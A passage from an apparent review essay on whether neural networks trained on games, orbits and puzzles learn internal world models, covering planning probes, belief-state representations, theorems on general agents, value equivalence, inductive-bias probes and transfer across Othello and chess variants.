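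The closest evidence comes from Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves from the board and a player rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) found that raising the rating made later layers more important to the network's moves. The shift was about as large for checkmates in one move as for checkmates in three. If the shift came from looking further ahead, one might expect it to be larger for the longer checkmates. Litman did not test directly whether Maia-3 represents future moves.

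The tests used on Leela would need some changes to work on transcript networks, which have no token for each square. A researcher could still train a probe to predict the move a player will make after their next one. The probe would have to beat a baseline that uses only the current board, since many replies, such as recapturing a piece, are easy to guess. The researcher would then have to disrupt the network's representation of the predicted move and check whether the network chose a different current move.

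Results on other puzzles suggest that ordinary next-token training may not fully develop look-ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training a network to compute several steps ahead internally before it chooses a token raised accuracy on 9 × 9 Sudoku from 15 to 35 percent.

### What the plans are about

Every plan researchers have found in these networks consists of moves inside the game. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the results on Leela and Sokoban "task-specific and horizon-bound". Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

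The Sokoban network's circling is the closest to an exception, because it seems to help the network compute. But the circling still consists of steps on the board, and the reward for solving levels is enough to explain it. The probes could not have detected plans about anything outside the game, since the researchers trained them only to predict game moves. The networks' inputs and rewards also came entirely from the game, so the networks had nothing else to plan about.

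## Why would predicting the next move lead to a model of the state?

The best prediction of the next move depends on the earlier moves only through the state they produced. A network that computes the state therefore doesn't have to learn a separate response to every sequence of moves. This explains why a network might learn the state but doesn't prove that it must, because the next prediction often requires only part of the state and a transformer can compute the rest later. Several formal results give conditions that make a model of the state more likely or unavoidable, and most of these results depend on a wide variety of tasks.

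### The state as a summary of the history

In a game of random legal moves, two histories that lead to the same board with the same player to move give every later move the same probability. In symbols:

P(next move | history) = P(next move | state)

There are usually far fewer states than histories. Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 possible move sequences, counting unfinished games, but only 5,478 positions. A network that memorized the right prediction for every sequence would have to learn the moves for each position about 100 times on average. Memorizing would not work in Othello because most long sequences never occur in training, but a rule about the board still applies to them.

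The state in this argument includes everything in the history that affects later moves, which can be more than the board. In human chess games, it also includes the players' skill, which Karvonen's networks represented.

The equation shows that the state is enough for the best prediction, but the network may not need all of it, and a shortcut may take less computation than computing the state.

### Two states with the same next moves

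A made-up process with four tokens and five states illustrates what next-token prediction does not determine. Whenever two tokens are legal, each is equally likely.

| State | Legal tokens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a or b | A after a, B after b |
| A | x or y | A after x, C after y |
| B | x or y | B after x, D after y |
| C | a | Start |
| D | b | Start |

Each round opens with a or b, continues with any number of x's and a y, and closes with the letter that opened it, as in "a x x y a". Before the y, state A (the round opened with a) and state B (it opened with b) allow the same next tokens with the same probabilities, so a network can predict perfectly in both without distinguishing them. After the y, however, the only legal token is a if the state was A and b if it was B.

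A network that no longer distinguishes A from B when it has to predict the closing letter can only guess, so it needs four bits per round on average to encode the tokens. The best possible predictor needs three, one for the opening letter and two for the choices between x and y. Training to predict the next token therefore rewards keeping A and B distinct, but the reward comes only at the closing letter, after the states themselves have occurred.

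A recurrent network has to carry the distinction through every x, because its stored state is its only record of the past. In a transformer, an attention head at the y can attend to the latest letter and copy it, so the activations at the x's need not contain the letter.

A transformer can wait until the last moment to look back here, because one step of attention recovers the difference. Working out the color of an Othello disc takes several layers, so a transformer does better if it can use partial results from earlier positions. Training can produce these results because it uses the error at a later move to adjust the computations at the earlier positions which that prediction reads from.

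The argument therefore makes different predictions for the two kinds of network:

| What the distinction affects | Accurate recurrent network | Accurate transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The next prediction | Represents it | Represents it by the last layer |
| Only later predictions | Represents it | May represent it in earlier layers, or work it out later |
| No prediction | Need not represent it | Need not represent it |

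The second row fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding in small grids that the middle layers arranged cells by position and the last layers by available moves. It also fits Othello-GPT, where the board is easier to read after the seventh layer than after the eighth.

A network should take longer to learn a distinction that rarely matters. If y followed only 1 percent of the time, a round would last 102 tokens on average, and separating A from B would save only one bit per round, so training would only weakly favor learning the distinction. Similarly, the taxi network learned which turns were legal before it could tell most intersections apart.

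### Tracking a hidden process

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but in many processes the tokens give only partial information about the state. The best a predictor can do then is keep a probability for each possible state and update these probabilities after every token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of probabilities a belief state and tests whether transformers represent it.

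They generated data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. If η is the row of current probabilities, the update after token x is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

For each pair of hidden states, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

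One of their examples repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The hidden states are Zero, One and Random, each named after the token that comes next. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which state the process is in.

| Tokens seen | Probability of Zero, One, Random | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that another 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
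| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Like states A and B above, all three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but not for the one after it. According to a theorem that Shai and colleagues cite, a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep every distinction that affects any part of the future.

For transformers, they only hypothesize that the same information must be present somewhere in the layers at each position. This can't be a general law, because a transformer can predict the made-up process perfectly with no trace of the opening letter at the x's. Whether trained transformers keep such information anyway has to be tested by experiment.

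The first experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the tokens, then fitted a linear map from its last-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal.

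The pattern became clearer during training, and networks that predicted better matched it more closely. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the map was not producing the fractal from arbitrary data.

In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, so a network could reproduce the fractal by representing only its predictions. A second process emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction, so a network that represented only its predictions could not distinguish them all.

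The researchers could not read these beliefs well from any single layer, including the last, but they could from the activations of all the layers combined. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31 percent. The network represented distinctions that its next prediction didn't need, and had lost some of them by the last layer. Combining the layers also gives the linear map more inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

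Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to test whether the networks use them. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly, although its beliefs can't be read linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

The formula updates the belief one token at a time, which a transformer can't do over a long sequence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined what attention does instead in transformers trained on Mess3. An attention head adds up contributions from earlier tokens and gives less weight to more distant ones. The activations after attention form a different fractal from the one formed by the correct beliefs. The final activations do match the correct beliefs, so the rest of the network must correct attention's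 approximation.

Shai and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why networks trained on games represent the board, because in a game with no hidden information the belief state corresponds to the board. But the processes they tested had at most five hidden states. Othello-GPT's residual stream is far too small to hold a separate probability for every possible board, so the network has to compress such beliefs, which it does by representing the squares separately. The theory specifies what information an ideal predictor needs, but not which compression a network will learn.

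### When training recovers the hidden variables

Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which training makes a network recover the variables behind its data. Their proofs assume that the network is biased toward simple functions, so they need a measure of simplicity.

In this analysis, every variable is a bit with the value +1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of those bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Copying one bit has degree 1. Checking whether three bits include an odd number of −1s has degree 3, because the answer depends on the product of all three. A network with a low-degree bias learns the solution whose parts have the lowest total degree.

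Whether such a network computes the hidden variables first or answers directly from the input depends on the tasks.

| Training tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| One task | The direct solution is never more complex |
| Many tasks that the hidden variables make simpler | Computing the hidden variables first is simpler overall once there are enough tasks |
| Many tasks drawn evenly from all possible functions | No representation has an advantage on average |
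| Many tasks, with extra weight on simple functions of the hidden variables | The simplest solution recovers every hidden variable |

By the second result, computing d hidden bits adds at most d² to the total degree, no matter how many tasks use them. Ten hidden bits add at most 100. If knowing the bits lowers the degree of every task by 2, the shared representation is simpler once there are more than 50 tasks.

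The third result explains why variety is not enough. A representation that makes some tasks simpler makes others more complex, and these effects cancel out over all possible functions. The true variables have an advantage only if the tasks tend to be simple in terms of them. Under the weighting in the last row, the network recovers the hidden bits exactly, except that their order may differ and some signs may be reversed.

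The proof of this last result has demanding conditions. The hidden variables and the data must determine each other exactly, and every combination of hidden values must be possible. The number of tasks must grow without limit, and the network must find the solution with the lowest total degree. Some tasks must also have a single hidden variable as their answer, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary in many settings.

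The network's architecture matters too, because a function that is simple to write down may be hard for a particular network to compute. Zhang and colleagues show that when this happens, the network can learn a complicated mixture of the hidden variables instead.

Next-move prediction can be seen as many tasks. At every turn, Othello-GPT has to predict whether each of 60 squares is a legal move, and all these predictions depend on the same board. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat next-token prediction as many tasks.

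Othello doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, however. The board does not determine the moves that led to it, and no output depends on only one square, since even the simplest legal move involves three. The theorem can therefore help explain why a shared representation of the board might be useful, but it doesn't prove that Othello-GPT had to learn one.

The same reasoning may explain why Othello-GPT labels discs "mine" and "yours". With those labels, the rules for a legal move don't depend on whose turn it is, so a network with a bias toward low degree should tend to use them.

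### Agents with many goals

Other theoretical work studies agents that act, rather than networks that predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of long goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. They define a world model as the probability that an action leads from one state to another, so their result is about a forward model.

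The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

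The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door 30 percent of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times, but first it chooses between two rooms. If it enters the left room, its goal is to open the door at most k times. If it enters the right room, its goal is to open the door more than k times. A competent agent should go right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. It should switch when k is close to 30, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability.

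Repeating this for every action and pair of states recovers the whole model. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for a transition with a probability of 50 percent.

| Failure rate, δ | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 percentage points | 0.75 points |
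| 0.9 | 22.4 points | 2.2 points |

Goals about 100 times as deep make the limit ten times as tight. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must reflect the environment accurately if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. The limit is less informative for rare events, because an error of one percentage point is small for a transition that happens half the time but large for one that happens once in 200 attempts.

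Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents could handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent "contains" the transition probabilities in the sense that someone who could give it many goals and watch its first moves could calculate them. It doesn't show that a probe could read them from the activations, or that the agent uses them to plan. As with other behavioral tests, a large enough lookup table would pass this one.

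*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, that the agent chooses deterministically and that it sees the full state. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. This is because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a room in each bet would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

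Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must handle. The original statement covers every goal up to depth n, and their number grows doubly exponentially with n. The new proof needs only goals built from two sequences, which are far fewer but still grow exponentially in number.

### One goal or a short horizon

The theorem implies little about an agent with a single short-range task. At a depth of one, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that this is more than a weakness of their method by constructing an agent that is optimal for every goal it has to reach with its next action, but whose choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1. A choice between two actions can show which is more likely to reach the goal immediately, but not how likely either is. Longer goals make it possible to estimate these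 probabilities because they involve repeated attempts.

An agent with only one goal is also hard to test, however long its horizon, because the proof works by changing the goal and finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. For example, a chess program that only tries to win can't be given the goal of losing a knight exactly 30 times.

Networks trained on game records are even further from the theorem's assumptions, because they receive no goals and predict other players' moves. The theorem neither implies nor rules out that they contain a forward model. Othello-GPT represents the board even though the theorem doesn't require it to.

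### Certifying part of a model

Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any agent that is less than optimal and whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100 percent, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

They therefore test one transition at a time. Their goals are like the bets on the door, in that the best possible chance of success depends on one transition probability and nothing else. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, its choices determine that probability with an error of at most:

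1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the earlier limit. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the new limit was 0.67 percentage points and the earlier one was 5.31. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the advantage holds for agents that rarely fail and goals of moderate depth.

The procedure also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. It can therefore check an agent's knowledge of a known environment, but it can't recover an unknown environment from the agent.

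Lu and colleagues built agents that planned routes using incomplete records of a maze with 625 states. The agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay at transitions that had passed the test, but they often got stuck in loops when the items were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The researchers had given the agents a model to plan with, so the experiment tests whether the procedure finds the accurate parts of a model, not whether agents develop one.

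They also prove that when an agent fails its goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices look competent. An observer who assumed that the agent was acting sensibly would then infer the wrong transition probabilities.

For a narrow agent, this work supports a claim only about the parts of the environment that the agent's goals test. A delivery robot that reliably plans routes through one building must encode information about how the doors on those routes behave, but its success doesn't show that it encodes anything about doors it never needs.

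### What an optimal player can ignore

The strongest case against expecting a full model comes from reinforcement learning. A player that only maximizes reward can treat two states as the same if the difference never affects the reward it can get. If a variant of Othello let black win at once by opening on C5, an optimal black player would need to know that one move and nothing about flips, lines or the rest of the board.

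Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise version for systems that learn a model in order to plan. Such a system estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards usually counting for less. It improves the estimate by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the states that may come next:

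new value of s = average of [ reward + γ × value of next state ]

The factor γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same new values for all the policies (ways of choosing actions) and value estimates that the system will use. The system can then use the simpler model, even if it predicts the wrong next states. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), such models can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

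The more uses a model has to serve, the less it can leave out. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 numbers that can vary independently. Suppose a model must give the right values for four independent policies and five independent value estimates. Grimm and colleagues derive a formula by which at most 200 of those numbers remain free. With ten value estimates, none remain free, so only the true model fits. Value equivalence thus leads to a conclusion similar to that of the theorem on general agents, which is that a narrow purpose leaves most of the model undetermined until enough different purposes are added to determine all of it.

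The argument applies less directly to networks that predict moves. A network trained on random Othello games has to give the right probability to every legal move, however bad, so it can't ignore a disc just because no good player would use it. It can ignore only differences in the board that never affect which moves are legal. A network trained on expert games can also ignore positions and moves that experts avoid.

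The Othello results point in this direction, since nonlinear probes read the board less accurately from the network trained on championship games than from the one trained on random games. But the random set had more than 100 times as many games, which could explain the difference by itself. Training both networks on the same number of games would separate the two explanations.

Value equivalence also describes which information a system can safely ignore, but training may not remove that information. Keeping it may barely affect performance if the network has capacity to spare, and training usually stops well before the network is optimal. The argument is stronger when capacity is scarce. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with limited capacity, fitted to predict every transition, can miss a solution that gives exactly the right values because it uses its capacity on details that don't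 matter for planning.

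## Does the learned model carry over to new tasks and changed rules?

Networks carry over some of what they learn to new tasks, but often less than the board or map that researchers can decode from their activations would suggest. A transformer that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly does not recover Newton's law of gravitation when researchers retrain it to predict forces. However, training on Othello moves helps a network answer new questions about the board, and a network trained on two versions of Othello uses largely the same board representation for both.

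### Why transfer is a stricter test

The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested a representation on the task that produced it. Suppose a researcher trains an Othello network on a new task, such as reporting which player has more discs. If the network uses its internal representation of the board, it should need few examples, and it should give the same answer for any two move sequences that lead to the same board. But its activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, and the network could learn to base its answer on that instead, even if a probe could still read the board.

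When examples are few, many rules fit them equally well. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use inductive bias to test for world models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They reason that a network that has learned the state should extrapolate from a small dataset as if the answer depended on the state.

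### The inductive bias probe

Despite its name, the inductive bias probe is not a classifier that reads activations. It fine-tunes the network (continues its training on new data) many times and compares the results. When the number of states is finite, it works like this:

1. The researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and labels 100 sequences according to the states they lead to.
2. A copy of the network trains briefly on these examples.
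3. The copy predicts labels for a separate set of sequences.
4. The researcher repeats this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. The researcher compares the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Since the labels are random, the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. The same-state score is high if two sequences that lead to the same state get the same prediction. The different-state score is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different predictions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to score high on both, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would still get a perfect same-state score.

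One of the test worlds is a line of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they should get the same label after every round of fine-tuning. A sequence that ends at position 4 should share their label only about half the time.

For worlds with continuous states, such as orbits, the researchers compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the network should too.

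### Orbits and Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's account. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of coordinates at regular intervals. On new systems, the squared error of its next-step predictions was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's last position.

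The network did poorly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, but the network predicted it poorly at the others. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best matches a set of numbers, to its predictions for new systems.

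The search produced a different formula for each of five random samples of predictions, and none was Newton's law. Three of the formulas did not include distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple model that received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. This time the search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

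The network clearly did not extrapolate according to Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that it uses different rules for different data, but the five formulas are weak evidence for that. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and it could return a different one for each sample of noisy predictions.

The way the researchers encoded the coordinates may partly explain the failure. They divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighboring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained network's token vectors and found that a linear probe on them accounted for 86 percent of the variation in position, which is too imprecise for calculating distances well.

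They then trained transformers on simpler orbits around a sun of fixed mass, giving them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The information linear probes could recover depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

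The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so the force was clearest in the network that was worse at the training task. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network's approach Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve.

The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly:

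next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Acceleration is proportional to force, so a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted position nearly gives the force. Any network that predicts the next position well from two earlier ones could therefore pass this probe. The researchers also did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so it is unknown whether better inputs would improve transfer.

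### Results on a line and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to five kinds of network trained on the line and Othello. As a baseline, they fine-tuned networks that started from random weights. The table shows the results for the transformer and the LSTM, an older recurrent design.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
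|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line task, the networks scored well with few positions, but their scores fell as the number rose to five. On Othello, training did not improve the transformer's same-state score, although its top choice of move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. Training lowered the different-state score in all five kinds of network, which means the trained networks gave more boards the same label.

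Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards with the same legal moves. To test this, they calculated the different-state score separately for boards that share their legal moves and boards that don't. The transformer scored 0.458 on boards that share them and 0.625 on boards that don't, and every other network also scored lower on boards that share them. They also fine-tuned a recurrent network to output the whole board. The board it produced often had some squares wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the real board.

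This grouping is real, but it explains little of the transformer's low Othello score. Its overall different-state score was 0.624, almost the same as its score for boards with different legal moves, so boards that share legal moves must have been too rare in the test to lower the total much. Grouping also doesn't prove that the network doesn't represent the state, as the results for the taxi network trained on random walks showed.

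### Do probe scores predict performance on new tasks?

The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three questions about an Othello board: which color has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and how black is doing along the edges. Training on Othello moves helped every network on every question. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75 to 96 percent on the first question, from 86 to 97 on the second and from 97 to nearly 100 on the third. So what the transformer learned from the moves was useful on new tasks, even though training had not improved its probe scores.

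Vafa and colleagues combine the two probe scores by dividing the same-state score by one minus the different-state score. They report that, across trained and untrained networks, this combined score correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

However, the paper reports the correlations without their signs, and correlations calculated from the scores in its tables match the reported figures in size but are negative. Networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse on the new questions. An untrained recurrent network with extreme scores accounts for much of the effect, but the correlations remain negative without it, so the problem also appears among the trained networks.

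| Network trained on Othello | Combined probe score | Accuracy on which color has more discs |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 3.1 | 79% |
| Mamba | 2.5 | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 2.1 | 97% |
| Transformer | 1.9 | 96% |
| LSTM | 1.4 | 90% |

The RNN, a simple recurrent network, has the best combined score but the worst accuracy. These results do not support the claim that the probe predicts performance on new tasks.

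### Objections to the probe

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the probe's results could reflect overwriting by the new training. When Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning to check this, the transformer's Othello scores barely changed between 50 and 500 training steps, which suggests that gradual overwriting is not the main problem.

The number of examples mattered much more. As it rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Because the scores depend so heavily on how many examples the researcher chooses, a single pair of scores is weak evidence of how much a network relies on the board.

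The random labels raise another difficulty because each depends on the whole board, so knowing who holds a particular square doesn't help predict the label of a new board. A network that represents both the board and the order of the moves could reasonably fit such labels using either. A low same-state score shows that fine-tuning didn't rely on the board alone, but the network may still represent the board.

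The Othello test also covers only the first ten moves of a game. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that contain the same moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't tell the final boards apart just by checking which squares had been played. But the test includes the earlier positions in each opening, and many of those have different squares occupied. This may be why an untrained transformer scored so well.

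### Two games in one network

Another way to study transfer is to train one network on several games and see what it shares between them. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this with ordinary Othello and three variants.

| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line flip |
| DelFlank | The opening discs are spread out, a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and enclosed discs disappear |
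| Iago | The rules are the same, but the tokens stand for different squares |

Each mixed network is the same size as Othello-GPT and was trained on 20 million games of each of two types. The input has no label identifying the game. The networks predicted both games almost as well as networks trained on only one.

The researchers trained separate linear probes for each game and used them to edit the networks' board representations, as in the original Othello experiments. Probes trained on ordinary Othello changed the predicted moves in NoMidFlip and DelFlank nearly as well as those games' own probes did. The mixed networks therefore use much the same board representation for both sets of rules.

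The probe directions for Iago at first seemed unrelated to those for ordinary Othello, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. The researchers then looked for a single rotation that would align the two sets. A rotation preserves the angles within a set, so it can't match each square separately. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98. The fair baseline is 0.68, which even randomly shuffled directions reach because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom.

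In a stronger test, the researchers gave the network ordinary Othello games, applied the rotation to its activations at one layer and checked whether it now predicted the matching Iago moves. It did so almost perfectly for new games, at every layer except the last.

The networks in all these experiments were trained on both games, so the results show that a network can share a representation between games it has learned, but not that the representation carries over to an unseen game. Researchers could test that by training a network on ordinary Othello alone and comparing how many NoMidFlip games it and an untrained network need to learn the new rules.

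### How the network selects the rules

The same series of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. The best prediction then depends on how likely each game is. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the two games to a small set of components in the fourth and fifth layers.

The fourth layer's MLP contributes most to distinguishing the two games. Its output separates them mainly on squares where their rules would leave different discs, and one attention head in the fifth layer then makes this information available to later layers. The researchers tested this mechanism on moves legal in only one of the two games. Before any edit, 48 percent of the probability the model gave to such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components one way raised this share to 68 percent, and pushing them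 the other way lowered it to 1 percent. Editing a different attention head in the fifth layer made no difference.

DelFlank is a different case because its games soon stop resembling ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10. On these rare sequences, the mixed network seems to settle on ordinary Othello early. Probes in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with 99 percent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent. Edits in the second or third layer made the network favor DelFlank moves and made the DelFlank board easier to read, while edits in the fifth layer had almost no effect.

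### When a shared board is not enough

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, tested directly whether a shared board produces transfer. They trained networks on Othello games written in two or more vocabularies, which stand for languages. When two vocabularies had four tokens in common, a probe trained on one read the board from the other with 97 percent accuracy. With no tokens in common, accuracy was only about 50 percent. However, they did not try rotating one board onto the other, and the Iago result suggests that the two may still have had the same structure.

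The researchers first trained the networks only on games with the same three opening moves, to leave room for improvement. They then fine-tuned them on more varied games in one vocabulary. The networks improved in that vocabulary but not in the other, even when the two vocabularies shared a board representation.

Transfer appeared when Hua and colleagues trained networks to write their predictions in one common vocabulary, whichever vocabulary the input used. Fine-tuning on one kind of input then improved predictions for the other. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning with separate vocabularies also teaches a network to favor one set of output tokens, which would hide any improvement in how it handles the board. Whether or not this explanation is right, their results show that a shared representation does not guarantee transfer.

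### Chess under unfamiliar conditions

Chess networks can apply the rules in positions very unlike their training data, at least when they receive the board as input. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's choice of move. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, or had two bishops on the same color of square.

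| Test | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for one side | 90.2% |
| Whole games of Chess960 | 99.4% |
| Whole games of Horde | 96.0% |

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network had never trained on this game, so its high rate of legal moves is evidence of transfer. Its strategy transferred less well. In tournaments against five weakened chess programs, it came third in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde.

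These tests don't require a network to work out the position, which is the harder part of the task for a network trained on move records. The pieces also mostly move as usual in both variants, so Mészáros and colleagues show that a network can apply rules it already knows to unfamiliar boards. A game like NoMidFlip would require it to learn a new rule.

### Training on the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues try to improve the learned model by changing the training objective. They add a small second network that predicts the transformer's next activations from its final activations and the next token. Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction easier, and the second network isn't needed afterwards.

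They prove that if the transformer predicts tokens perfectly and the second network predicts activations perfectly, the activations at each position must contain all the past information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. This is because the current activations are enough to predict the next token, then the next activations, then the token after that, and so on to the end, without using earlier positions. In the made-up process from the previous section, a transformer trained this way would have to carry the opening letter through every step instead of looking it up at the end.

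Training a network to predict several future tokens at once improved its performance on taxi routes with detours as much as the new objective did. However, the new objective also raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71, whereas the score was 0.64 when the network was trained to predict several tokens.

The objective also helped on some puzzles. In Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy on targets left out of training from 33 to as much as 59 percent. Training to predict several tokens reached 57 percent. But these tests use new examples of the task the network trained on. Teoh and colleagues come closest to testing new tasks when they give a set of standard questions to language models with 1.3 billion weights, and there average accuracy rose only from 58.8 to 59.2 percent.

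In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach with Rubik's Cubes. They trained some transformers to predict the color of every square after a series of random moves, then to solve cubes, and then improved them by reinforcement learning. These networks represented the cube more accurately than networks trained only on solutions, responded better to edits of that representation, and solved more cubes after reinforcement learning.

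Networks gained more from reinforcement learning when a probe could read the cube more accurately from their representations. Across 41 networks, the correlation was 0.80 for small cubes and 0.35 for standard ones. Excluding the networks with the worst representations raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. The 41 networks differed in how much they had been trained on colors, so extra training could explain part of the correlation. But when a fixed amount of data was split between training on colors and training on solutions, networks that trained for long enough did best with about an eighth of the data used for colors.

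## Would a narrowly trained system come to model the world outside its task?

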